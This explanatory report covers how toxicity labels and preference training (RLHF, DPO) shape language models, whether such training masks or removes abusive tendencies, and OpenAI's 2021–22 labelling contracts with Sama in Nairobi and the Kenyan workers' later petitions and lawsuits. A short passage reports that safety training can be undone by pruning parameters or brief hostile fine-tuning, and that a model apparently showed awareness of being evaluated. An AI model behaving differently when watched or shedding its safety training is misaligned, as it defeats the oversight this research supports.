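# Toxicity Filtering and Human Feedback: Kenyan Labelling Work and the Limits of Preference Training

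## How toxicity labels and human preferences are used in training

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet and some of it abusive. Developers use "toxicity" to mean abusive, hateful or threatening text and graphic sexual or violent content, though the exact definition varies between datasets. They have two main ways to keep toxic text out of their models' output. Filters are separate programs that detect harmful text and block or remove it. Preference training changes the model itself so that it more often gives the answers that judges prefer.

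Toxicity filtering and preference training both rest on human judgements. Some of the judgements behind ChatGPT came from workers in Nairobi who took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, hired them through the outsourcing firm Sama in 2021 and 2022. Researchers disagree about whether the training changes what a model is disposed to do or only makes the bad behaviour harder to see.

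### Why a model trained on the internet produces abuse

The first stage of building a language model is pretraining. The model predicts the next piece of a passage, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, or parameters, so that the piece that really came next becomes more probable. Only the accuracy of the prediction counts, so if a certain kind of forum post tends to continue with an insult, the model is trained to predict the insult.

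*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measured how much toxic text there was in training data. Perspective API, an automated detector, marked as toxic 4.3% of the roughly eight million web documents used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and 2.1% of a public imitation of that collection. OpenAI had already excluded a list of offensive forums from the original. Newer collections contain similar proportions. Using a different definition, *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) found that toxic pages made up 2.1% to 4.1% of the text in three widely used web datasets.

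Models can produce toxic text even if only a few per cent of their training data is toxic. Gehman and colleagues cut 100,000 web sentences in half and had five models continue the openings, 25 times each, without asking for abuse. With toxic openings, GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation 87% of the time. With harmless openings, the figure was still 50%. The measure is harsh, since one toxic continuation in 25 counts as a failure, and some of the harmless openings lent themselves to toxic continuations. Those that led every model to produce toxic text often ended in an opening quotation mark or a phrase like "full of".

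### What a toxicity label is

A toxicity label is a person's judgement of whether a passage belongs to a listed category of harmful content, so much depends on the list. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the one OpenAI used for its moderation classifier, a program that scores text for harm. The list has five main categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment), some of them divided into grades of severity. A call for violence against an ethnic group ranks above a derogatory stereotype, and a hateful remark that someone quotes to comment on it does not count as undesired. The sentence "I will kill you" gets the violence label, even though it might not bother anyone in a novel.

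When the instructions are vague, annotators rely on their own sense of what is offensive, and their labels become inconsistent. OpenAI held regular sessions to review disputed cases and rewrote the instructions afterwards. The rules can be quite specific. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists thirteen categories and reserves "hate" for attacks on groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion or caste, while abuse of other groups, such as chess players, is classed as harassment.

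The most common difficulty is telling harmful text from text about harm. An article on suicide prevention contains many of the same words as a post that encourages suicide. A filter that didn't separate the two would remove a lot of medical writing and journalism along with the abuse. Mendu and colleagues therefore use three labels, "safe", "topical" and "toxic". Topical pages made up 3.4% to 10.6% of their web datasets. Even two specialists with more than five years' practice each did not fully agree when they labelled the same test pages. Their agreement score was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

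### Where the judgements enter

Developers can use such labels to remove text before pretraining. Nobody can read trillions of words, so people label a sample, and a classifier trained on that sample scores the rest. Developers then remove any text that scores above a chosen threshold. The practice continues in current models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, among the sources and states that the company filtered its data for quality and safety before training.

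A classifier can also check a finished model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI's guide for developers suggests using the scores to filter content, send a request to a human reviewer, or act against the account behind it. The same classifier can screen training data. OpenAI screened GPT-5's training data with a combination of safety classifiers and its Moderation API, which outside developers use to check live traffic.

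The remaining use is preference training, in which a judge assesses the model's own answers and the training algorithm changes the weights to make the better answers more probable. Only this use rewards or penalises the model for what it wrote. Screening the training text changes what the model learns from, and checking its inputs and outputs does not change the model.

Perrigo (2023) reported in Time magazine that OpenAI had confirmed that Kenyan workers in Nairobi contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which OpenAI later built into ChatGPT, and to the removal of toxic data from training sets. Both uses are filtering, and the public record does not show that these workers supplied the comparisons for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of preference training.

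OpenAI's own wording has blurred the difference between toxicity labelling and RLHF. In ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition*, a company spokesperson calls data annotation one of many streams of work "to collect human feedback", a phrase that in this field usually suggests RLHF. But the workers' petition to Kenya's parliament, quoted in the same article, describes viewing and categorising violent and sexual material. A later TIME profile of Richard Mathenge, one of the workers, also describes the team reading and classifying examples. None of these accounts mentions choosing between two answers from a model. OpenAI could have reused the labels in other ways, but nobody has shown that it did.

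### RLHF, step by step

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, and OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) is the standard example. Developers train a pretrained model a little further on examples of good answers and keep a frozen copy of the result as the reference model. The model then writes two answers to each of a great many prompts, and an annotator picks the better answer in each pair.

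People are too slow to judge every answer that a model will produce in training, so the developers build a stand-in. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number r, a prediction of how much judges would like the answer. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model ties these numbers to the annotators' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

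If answer A has a reward of 2.0 and answer B a reward of 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula predicts that annotators will prefer A about 82% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82%. A reward therefore differs from a toxicity label, which places a passage in a category. The comparison behind a reward only ranks an answer against the one it was paired with, so one answer ranks higher even when both are vile.

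In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The algorithm does not maximise reward alone. It maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the reference model)

The distance is a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. β (beta) sets how heavily this distance is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for the sort of text it learned from, so a model that drifts far from such text can get meaningless high scores. Without the penalty, the model might also settle on a single high-scoring answer.

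This objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, the ideal trained model gives each answer

new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β)

where the sign ∝ means that one rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that some prompt has only two possible replies. The reference model gives the toxic reply 10% and the polite reply 90%. The toxic reply's reward is 3 lower, and β is 1. Its weight is then 0.10 × e^(−3), or about 0.005, against 0.90 for the polite reply. After rescaling, the toxic reply has a probability of about 0.55%.

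That is a fall by a factor of 18, and most users would never notice the toxic replies that remained. Someone who drew 25 replies to this prompt would still have about a 13% chance of seeing the toxic one at least once. The result also depends on the reference model, because the formula multiplies that model's probabilities. If a more loaded prompt led the reference model to give the toxic reply 90% of the time, the ideal trained model would still give it about 31% of the time with the same reward gap of 3. A larger gap or a smaller β would make the toxic reply rarer on both prompts, but no finite reward would eliminate it.

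The formula does not prove that preference training only hides unwanted tendencies. A probability above zero does not indicate a hidden tendency, because the standard design of language models gives every possible word some probability, even in a model trained only on harmless text. The formula also describes the best possible result for every prompt under a given reward. Real training covers a limited set of prompts, stops early, and adjusts weights that all prompts share, so its effects can extend to untried prompts or fail to reach them. The reward model may also be wrong about an unusual answer. Finally, the formula describes only the probabilities of outputs, and two networks with identical outputs on every prompt could compute them quite differently.

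Rafailov and colleagues used the same solution to remove the separate reward model, in a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Rearranged, the formula expresses the reward of an answer as β times the logarithm of (new probability / reference probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so the annotators' choices can train the language model directly. For each pair, the algorithm raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, both relative to the reference model. It makes the largest adjustments for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the penalty for leaving the reference model is still present implicitly, because the reference probabilities are part of the quantity that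 training minimises. DPO is simpler to run than RLHF, which has made it convenient to study in experiments on toxicity.

### Disposition, capability and masking

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it, and philosophers call such a property a disposition. In this report, a disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way over a range of conditions, including conditions absent from training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) collects problem cases for the obvious definition of a disposition as a conditional, such as "the glass would break if struck". A carefully packed glass will survive a blow, but on the usual view it is as fragile as before, and the packing masks its fragility by blocking the process that leads from blow to breakage. Conversely, a styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it mimics fragility if a person who hates the sound of styrofoam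 stands within earshot and tears up any dish that someone strikes.

Masking a language model's behaviour means making it rarer in ordinary use while leaving what produces it largely intact. An external filter fits this definition almost perfectly, since removing the filter leaves the model unchanged. Preference training fits less well because it changes the model itself. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues on these grounds against the idea of a neutral core with a detachable layer of manners on top, since RLHF updates the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills and so produces a different model. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, cites work by Jain and colleagues for the view that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses abilities without removing them.

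The two positions are closer than they sound, because training can change the shared weights and still leave in place most of what enables the model to produce abuse. Whether to call this a masked disposition is partly a matter of wording, and philosophers disagree about the similar case of a glass packed to keep it from breaking. Some hold that the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. Philosophers also disagree over whether something inside an object can mask its disposition. For a model, it is more useful to ask under which conditions the abuse returns, and how easily.

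*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capabilities from propensities, its term for systematic tendencies. In its model, the chance of success at a task rises steadily with capability, but is high only within a certain band of a propensity, because too much or too little can spoil the result. The paper names toxicity as an example of a propensity, though the four it tests are milder, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue.

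A good model needs some of the capabilities it would use to produce abuse. It has to identify slurs to moderate a forum or translate a court record. In an example from Rafailov and colleagues, developers want a model to recognise a false belief that half the population holds, but not to assert it in half of its answers. So a polite model's ability to produce abuse does not by itself show that it is disposed to do so.

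### Four kinds of evidence

The simplest evidence is how a model behaves on ordinary prompts. This measures how often users will encounter abuse, which is what a company selling a chatbot most needs to know. It cannot show whether training removed the tendency to produce abuse or only masked it, because abuse would be rare in either case.

A model can behave differently in unfamiliar settings than in familiar ones. Gehman and colleagues gave GPT-2 an extra round of pretraining on non-toxic text, which is not preference training but raises the same measurement problem. When the model wrote with no prompt, the chance of at least one toxic passage in 25 fell from 33% to 9%, a reduction of nearly three quarters. When it continued toxic openings, the chance fell from 88% to 59%, a reduction of only a third.

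Tests of this kind can always be extended to another setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports strong resistance to adversarial prompts, half of which came from an attacking program that OpenAI had kept out of the training. The company later added a note that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and it listed the model's apparent awareness of being evaluated as a limitation. Failures also need careful interpretation. If a prompt dictates a slur and the model repeats it, the test shows that the model can produce the slur, but it may not show that the model would do so without being told to.

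Researchers can also look inside the network. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a version of GPT-2 to avoid toxic text. Its average toxicity score on a set of difficult prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the weights hardly changed, and the components that promote toxic words were still there. The researchers concluded that the model had learned to bypass these components. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) examined four models and found that reduced activation of toxic components explained only 2.5% to 24% of the improvement, with the rest spread across the network. These findings can't be seen in the models' outputs. If a toxic component survives training but is hardly ever activated in use, its presence doesn't establish what the model is disposed to do.

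The last kind of evidence is durability, or how much further training or tampering it takes to bring the behaviour back. Yang and colleagues cite a finding by Wei and colleagues that removing the right 3% of a model's parameters can undo its safety training. Changes made during pretraining can last longer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes 6.9-billion-parameter models with safety built into pretraining that stayed resistant through 10,000 steps of malicious training on biothreat material. This is encouraging for preventing dangerous expertise, because a model can lack the necessary knowledge. The result may carry over poorly to abuse, which takes little knowledge beyond ordinary English.

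A change that is hard to undo may still apply only in the settings that the training covered. When a few hundred hostile examples turn a polite model abusive, they may have uncovered an old tendency or taught a new one. To tell which, an experimenter has to train a second model, one that never learned the abuse, on the same examples and see whether it takes longer to become abusive.

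## OpenAI's labelling contracts with Sama in Nairobi, 2021 to 2022

Most of what the public knows about the labelling in Nairobi comes from Perrigo's Time investigation, published in January 2023, about seven weeks after ChatGPT came out. It draws on hundreds of pages of internal documents from Sama and OpenAI, including payslips, and on interviews with four Sama employees who had worked on the project and who spoke anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods. Documents support the account of the contracts and of the images that Sama delivered, and Sama did not dispute the hourly rate. Sama and the workers disagree about the daily quotas and the quality of the counselling, and the evidence on those points is mostly their own statements.

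### The contracts and the work

Sama was based in San Francisco, had workers in Kenya, Uganda and India, and marketed itself as an "ethical AI" company. *The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023) reports that Leila Janah founded Sama in 2008 as a non-profit to reduce poverty by giving disadvantaged people digital work. Sama later became a for-profit company but kept the mission as part of its brand.

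In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, for labelling written descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Sama divided some three dozen workers into three teams, one for each subject. From November OpenAI sent them tens of thousands of passages, from about 100 words to well over 1,000 words long. Most of the workers were "agents", the most junior grade, and more senior quality analysts checked their labels. Richard Mathenge, who led a team working on sexual content, said in TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT* that the categories included child sexual abuse, erotic content, illegal content and non-sexual content.

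Some passages did not fit the categories. In early March 2022, a labeller read an erotic story about a comic-book character. The opening made clear that the sex was not consensual, but later the character seemed to go along with it. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label the passage as sexual violence. The document that Perrigo saw contains no answer, and OpenAI declined to comment. The choice of label would have affected how the future filter treated consent. She noticed the problem only because she had read well past the opening, so nobody could label such a text reliably by skimming it.

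### Quotas and pay

Three of the workers said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama put the figure at 70. The two sides also gave different pay ranges, and the last three rows of the table derive from their figures.

| | Workers and documents, in Perrigo | Sama's statement, in Perrigo |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
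| Lowest pay per shift (derived) | $11.88 | $13.14 |
| Lowest pay per passage (derived) | about 5 to 8 cents | about 19 cents |
| Time per passage (derived) | about 2 to 4 minutes | nearly 8 minutes |

The gap in pay per passage comes almost entirely from the quota, since the two lowest wages differ by only 14 cents an hour. A 1,000-word passage takes about four minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so a quota of 250 would have been feasible only if most passages were short.

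Agents earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, plus a monthly bonus of about $70 for the explicit material and commission for accuracy and speed. An agent who exceeded every target could take home $1.44 an hour, and only the quality analysts could reach $2. Sama declined to say which jobs paid close to $3.74.

Sama also gave a monthly pay range that is hard to reconcile with that upper figure. In Quartz's *Open AI underpaid 200 Kenyans to perfect ChatGPT then sacked them* (2023), the company said it paid 26,600 to 40,000 shillings a month, or $210 to $323. For a month of 22 nine-hour shifts, that is $1.06 to $1.63 an hour, which is closer to the workers' account than to Sama's hourly range. The monthly range may cover different staff or leave out bonuses.

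Kenya has no single minimum wage, so whether these wages were low by Kenyan standards depends on the benchmark. The minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour, more than an agent could take home. The comparison is a little unfair to Sama, since take-home pay is after tax and legal minimums are normally stated before tax. Sama told Quartz that it paid more than double the Kenyan minimum wage and almost double what other content moderation firms in East Africa paid.

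OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, six to nine times what the workers took home. CBS News' *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future* reports the same rate, citing documents that 60 Minutes reviewed. Sama replied that the rate had to cover all its costs, including infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders.

### Counselling

The workers could attend sessions with "wellness" counsellors, but all four told Perrigo that the sessions were unhelpful, and rare because of pressure to produce more. Two said that Sama offered them only group sessions, and one said that managers repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Sama said that the claim about group sessions was incorrect and that its employees could see licensed therapists alone or in groups at any time.

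Mathenge told TheWrap that the counsellor asked basic questions such as "What is your name?" and did not seem qualified. Sama's account of its policy and the workers' account of their experience could both be accurate, because workers may have had a right to see a therapist but little chance to use it without missing a target.

OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It said it had understood that Sama offered one-to-one counselling, limited each worker's exposure to explicit content, and let workers refuse any task without penalty. OpenAI also told TheWrap that it had asked Sama for more information about working conditions, and that Sama had then said it was leaving content moderation. These statements describe what OpenAI believed about the arrangements, but do not show that it checked them while the labelling was under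 way.

### The image pilot and the end of the contracts

In February 2022 Sama began a pilot for a separate OpenAI project to collect sexual and violent images. The work appears to have been unrelated to ChatGPT. OpenAI, which also builds image generators, did not specify the project's purpose beyond saying that labelling harmful images was a necessary step in making its tools safer.

Sama delivered a sample of 1,400 images to OpenAI, which paid $787.50, or about 56 cents an image. The total is also exactly 63 hours at $12.50, so Sama may have charged for its time at the usual rate. The bill used OpenAI's internal codes for harmful content. V3 stood for graphic death, violence or serious injury, and C3 covered material such as rape and sexual slavery. Some of the images were coded C4, for child sexual abuse.

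The two companies explained this differently. Sama said its agreement had not mentioned illegal content, and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" about some illegal categories after the work had begun. After its East African team objected, Sama stopped the pilot and gave notice on all its OpenAI work. Sama also said the staff who dealt with OpenAI had not put the request through the proper checks, and it dismissed some of them. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication, saying it had never intended anyone to collect C4 material, did not need it for its filters, and had told Sama so as soon as it learned of the attempt.

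OpenAI first confirmed that the batch included C4 images, but later said that it had not opened the content and so could not confirm that any were there. It may have relied on Sama's labels for the first statement. Perrigo does not reproduce the additional instructions, which would show what OpenAI had asked for.

Four Sama employees said managers told them the work was cancelled because of an article in Time. Published on 14 February 2022, it investigated Sama's moderation work for Facebook, where employees viewed videos of killings and child abuse for as little as $1.50 an hour. Three days later, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, wrote to senior colleagues that the company would be "winding down the OpenAI work". The timing fits the managers' explanation but does not rule out the company's, because the image pilot was going wrong in the same month.

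Sama told the workers in late February that it no longer wanted to expose them to such content. One worker recalled the group replying that "for us, it was a way to provide for our families." Sama moved most of them to lower-paying projects without the bonus for explicit content, and the rest lost their jobs. The bonus had made up nearly 30% of an agent's monthly pay before commission. Sama delivered its last labels in March, eight months before the contracts were due to end, and OpenAI put their final value at about $150,000. In January 2023 Sama announced that it would end all its remaining work with sensitive content, eliminating about 200 more jobs in Nairobi.

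### Was the work exploitative?

Sama's defenders can point to a randomised trial, which is much stronger evidence than most employers have that their jobs benefit workers. *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021) followed 1,115 young people who had applied for Sama's ten-day training course. They were randomly assigned to receive training alone, training and a referral for a job at Sama, or neither. About two and a half years later, people with training and a referral were earning 37% more than those with neither, and their unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower. The difference in earnings was 60% for women and 26% for men. Only about half of those referred ever worked at Sama, so the gain for people who got the job was probably larger. Training without a referral produced no clear gain in earnings, which suggests that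 the job itself made the difference.

The alternatives were poor. The untreated group earned an average of 13,440 shillings a month, according to J-PAL's summary of the same trial, *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*, while an agent on the OpenAI project had a basic salary of 21,000. Much of that advantage came from having a job, since 30% of the untreated group were unemployed. If those people earned nothing, the others averaged about 19,200 shillings, not far below the agent's basic salary. Prices had also risen by the time OpenAI's work began, so the real gap was smaller.

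Interviews at Sama support the trial's main finding. Muldoon and colleagues visited three of its centres in Kenya and Uganda in 2023 and conducted 46 interviews. One manager estimated that Sama paid 10% to 15% more than the local market for outsourced office work, and people who had worked elsewhere ranked it among the better employers. Some had used their wages to pay off debts or support relatives. The labellers' unhappiness at losing the OpenAI work also supports the finding.

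However, the trial ended in 2020, before the OpenAI contracts, and its participants did different work, such as tagging images and classifying data. It measured their income and life satisfaction but not the effects of reading about abuse all day. The trial is good evidence that a job at Sama usually left workers better off financially than the alternatives, but it provides no evidence about whether the OpenAI work was worth the psychological harm.

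#### Consent

Mathenge's case complicates the simplest defence of the contracts, which is that adults chose the work. He applied to Sama in 2021 and started by labelling laser scans for self-driving cars. When that project ended, Sama transferred him to OpenAI's texts. TheWrap reports that weighing up the risks would have seemed a luxury to him during the pandemic, when getting any work was "a blessing in itself".

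Even a worker who knew what the passages contained had a financial reason not to refuse them. Muldoon and colleagues report that Sama estimated a living wage in Kenya for 2022 at 27,469 shillings a month. An agent's basic salary was well below that, but the bonus for explicit material, worth about 8,600 shillings at the exchange rate in Perrigo, brought monthly pay to roughly 29,600, above Sama's estimate. Opting out may have carried no formal penalty, as OpenAI believed, but the workers Sama later moved to other projects lost the bonus.

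Sama told Quartz that its pay was "well above the living wage", but the bottom of the pay range it gave, 26,600 shillings, was below its own estimate of the living wage. A senior manager told Muldoon and colleagues that Sama treated the living wage as a benchmark and met it for everyone only when bonuses and benefits were counted.

#### Psychological harm

Harm that builds up over months also weakens the argument from consent, because workers cannot easily foresee it when they accept the job. In a Columbia Journalism Review interview, *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* (2023), Perrigo later admitted that he had needed some time to understand how reading could traumatise someone the way videos do. A source explained that after weeks and months of such texts, the content "seeps into your brain".

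All four workers in the Time investigation described lasting mental scars. Mophat Okinyi, a quality analyst on Mathenge's team, told TheWrap about his insomnia, anxiety, depression and panic attacks, and said his wife had left him after seeing him change. He and Mathenge were also proud of having made ChatGPT safer. Interviews like these are enough to establish that some workers suffered badly, but they cannot be used to estimate how common such harm was among the three dozen workers, or how much of it better counselling and lower quotas would have prevented.

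In 2022, after criticism of its working conditions, Sama set up an "ethics guild" to review new projects, which led the company to reject some, according to *Fairwork AI Ratings 2023* (Cant, Ustek Spilda and colleagues, 2023). Cant and colleagues drew on the same 2023 fieldwork as Muldoon and colleagues, so the two publications are not independent evidence. In their interviews, they still found secondary traumatic stress, the distress that comes from repeated exposure to other people's trauma.

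#### Bargaining power

A worker who can be replaced within days is in a poor position to ask for a lower quota or a better therapist. Sama's senior management told Muldoon and colleagues that most employees might be on yearly contracts, but most of the workers interviewed had contracts of one or three months. Between projects, Sama put people "on the bench", where they waited without pay for another contract. Some workers skipped lunch or worked extra hours because they feared being benched. Leaving for a better job was also hard. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* describes a Kenyan data worker whose experience of tagging photos and prompting chatbots has little value to other employers.

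These contract terms come from research done after OpenAI's project had ended, so they may not match the labellers' terms exactly. In 2023 Cant and colleagues at first found no evidence that Sama met any of their ten standards for fair work, but raised its score to 5 after the company made or promised 24 changes. Fairwork (2025), the Oxford-based project behind both assessments, lowered the score to 3 and could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of those changes. Sama had raised its lowest salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings a month, which was above the legal minimum but below independent estimates of a living wage. Workers still said they were afraid to complain. The lower score may partly reflect poorer access, since Sama did not let the researchers visit its sites for the second assessment and Fairwork gives no point without sufficient evidence.

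Muldoon and colleagues blame the market more than one firm's conduct. Clients can move labelling across the world for a small saving, so a supplier that pays workers much more than its rivals do risks losing the contract. They conclude that improvements have to come from outside pressure, through clients, regulation or organised workers. Some of the labellers have since organised through a petition to parliament and a union.

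#### The gap between the contract rate and the wage

The difference between $12.50 and $1.32 an hour is the best-known fact about the case, but it was not all profit for Sama, because an outsourcing firm also has to pay for offices, computers, managers and idle time. The hourly comparison may also exaggerate the gap. Three dozen people working for four months on an agent's basic pay and explicit-content bonus would have earned about $35,000 in total, nearly a quarter of the $150,000 that OpenAI said the contracts were worth. This estimate is rough because nobody has published how many hours each person worked, and senior staff earned more. Without Sama's accounts, we can't tell how much of the remainder was profit.

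Sama and its critics also compare the wage with pay in the United States, and draw opposite conclusions. Sama told Quartz that its wages were comparable to $30 to $45 an hour in the US, presumably allowing for the lower cost of living in Kenya. Naftali Wambalo, a former Sama worker, told CBS News that a company that would pay $30 for a job at home should not decide that $2 is enough because the worker is Kenyan. Cheaper housing and food justify some difference in pay, but the wage should still cover a decent life at Kenyan prices, the standard Sama had set for itself.

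The job beat the alternatives, but its terms could still have been unfair, because one side can take most of the benefit from a deal that helps both, especially when the other cannot afford to refuse. Higher pay would have cost little for OpenAI, which was reportedly in talks with investors at a $29 billion valuation in January 2023. Doubling an agent's lowest take-home wage would have required another $1.32 an hour, or somewhat more with tax. If Sama had passed all of that on, OpenAI's rate would have risen by a little over a tenth, adding some $20,000 to $25,000 to contracts worth $200,000.

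## Petitions, unions and lawsuits by Kenyan workers since 2022

Two groups of former Sama workers have sought redress in Kenya. The annotators who labelled text for OpenAI petitioned parliament in 2023. The moderators who reviewed Facebook posts have been suing Sama and Meta, Facebook's parent company, since 2022. Kenyan judges have ruled that the moderators can sue Meta in Kenya, but no court has yet decided whether either company wronged them. There is no known Kenyan lawsuit against OpenAI over the labelling.

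### The annotators' petition and the union

In July 2023 Richard Mathenge and three former colleagues petitioned Kenya's National Assembly. They asked it to investigate Sama and other firms that do similar work for foreign technology companies, and to recommend a law on outsourcing harmful technology work. They also wanted Kenya's safety legislation to treat exposure to harmful content as an occupational hazard.

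Parliament can hold an inquiry and change the law, but it cannot award damages, so the petition was unlikely to bring the four men compensation. More than three years later, no inquiry report or legislation in response to the petition has become public.

Hellerstein (2023), in *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, reported that two months before the petition, more than 150 annotators and moderators who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT announced a drive to create a trade union for content moderators across Africa. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks such disputes, says Kenya's Communications Workers' Union supported them.

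The African Content Moderators Union has since worked with the Swiss non-profit Personaldata.io to map the flow of data from 39 African countries through subcontractors to clients including Meta, OpenAI and Samsung, according to BHRRC. Most of the subcontractors were in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe. Workers in such a chain may not know which company to complain to.

### The moderators' two cases

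Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts at Sama's Nairobi office, filed the first case in May 2022 for himself and other current and former moderators. He alleges irregular pay, inadequate mental health support, union busting and human trafficking. According to BHRRC's summary, the trafficking claim is that Sama used misleading job advertisements, with no warning of what the work involved, to bring disadvantaged people to Nairobi from elsewhere in Kenya and Africa. Sama called the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing". It told the court that it had dismissed Motaung lawfully and that, as a foreigner living abroad, he had no right to bring the case.

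The second case followed the closure of the Facebook operation in early 2023. More than 180 moderators sued over their dismissal that March. They also allege that Meta told Majorel, the Luxembourg-based firm that took over the work, not to hire anyone who had worked for Sama.

Hellerstein writes that Sama ended its agreement with Meta, but Nothias, in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, writes that Meta decided to close the centre. The difference could matter at trial, because a client that decides when a whole workforce loses its jobs looks more like an employer.

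How much the dismissed moderators are seeking is also uncertain. AP reports $1.6 billion, which would be more than $8 million each. Nothias gives the same figure for a different claim, a restitution fund for victims of hateful posts in Ethiopia, so some reports may have confused the two.

One of the workers Hellerstein interviewed was a former science lecturer from Ethiopia, whom she calls Wabe. He worked eight-hour shifts for less than $2 an hour and had 60 to 70 seconds to judge each photo or video. In January 2022 he opened a livestream of a massacre in the Ethiopian civil war and recognised the victims as people he had grown up with. When he asked for a five-minute break, his supervisor refused. He had been tortured and imprisoned in Ethiopia, so he did not feel able to leave the job and go home.

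### Whether Meta could be sued in Kenya

Meta first tried to be removed from both cases. The two Meta companies involved are incorporated in the United States and Ireland. According to NTV Kenya's *Court of Appeal rules Meta can be sued in Kenyan courts*, they argued that they had no operations in Kenya, that the country's constitution does not apply beyond its borders, and that the moderators were not their employees.

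The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, replied that a company can do business in a country without an office there. Facebook has millions of Kenyan users and earns money from them, and she said Meta pays Kenya's tax on digital services. The moderation centre for the wider region was also in Nairobi.

Kenyan rules also required Motaung to get the court's permission before serving legal papers on a company abroad, and he had not done so. In February 2023, Justice Jacob Gakeri of the Employment and Labour Relations Court nevertheless refused to drop Meta from the case and gave Motaung a chance to apply for permission.

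Nothias attributes this ruling partly to the argument that Meta has extensive commercial operations in Kenya. But in the passage that the Court of Appeal later quoted, Gakeri reasoned more narrowly that removing Meta from the case over a fault in serving the papers would leave important questions unanswered, and that procedure should not normally defeat justice. In January 2024, he gave Motaung the necessary permission.

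Meta asked the Court of Appeal to halt Motaung's case in the meantime. The judges refused in July 2023 (*Meta Platforms, Inc & another v Motaung & another*, Kenya Law, 2023). They said jurisdiction concerns a court's power over the subject of a dispute, the parties, and claims of a certain age. The labour court clearly had power over a labour dispute, and nobody suggested that Meta had immunity or that Motaung had sued too late. The judges considered Meta's argument that it was a foreign entity a different kind of issue, which needed evidence "to be tested during the trial".

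In the dismissal case, the labour court ruled in April 2023 that it had jurisdiction. Nothias reports that a judge there also held that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they worked in Facebook's own software. The judge made that finding before any trial.

The Court of Appeal heard Meta's appeals in the two cases together and dismissed them on 20 September 2024. According to NTV Kenya, the court concluded that the moderators had faced a real threat of losing their jobs, and that the labour court had acted properly and within its jurisdiction when it intervened. Both cases could therefore go to trial in Kenya, but the judges did not find that Meta had broken the law.

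#### What the companies won

Meta and Sama also won a ruling that day. Muthoni (2024), in *Loss and win for Meta and moderators*, reports that the Court of Appeal lifted orders Justice Byram Ongaya had made in June 2023. Those orders required psychiatric and medical care for the moderators and stopped Sama from making them redundant. The court held that Ongaya should have heard the companies first and set an end date for the ban on redundancies. The moderators could continue their case, but they lost the care Ongaya had ordered more than a year earlier.

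Meta had agreed in August 2023 to try to settle through mediation, with Kenya's former chief justice, Willy Mutunga, as the proposed mediator, but the talks collapsed in October. Mutemi accused the companies of "buying time". In December the labour court refused to hold Meta in contempt.

#### The delay since 2024

The moderators expected rulings in both cases on 12 February 2026, but Justice Nduma Nderi postponed them without setting a new date, according to allAfrica's *Kenya: Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry* (2026). Naftali Wambalo, one of the claimants, complained that the delay in hearing the petition was adding to their psychological harm. Nothias's history of the cases, based on a talk given in late March 2026, lists no appeal ruling after September 2024.

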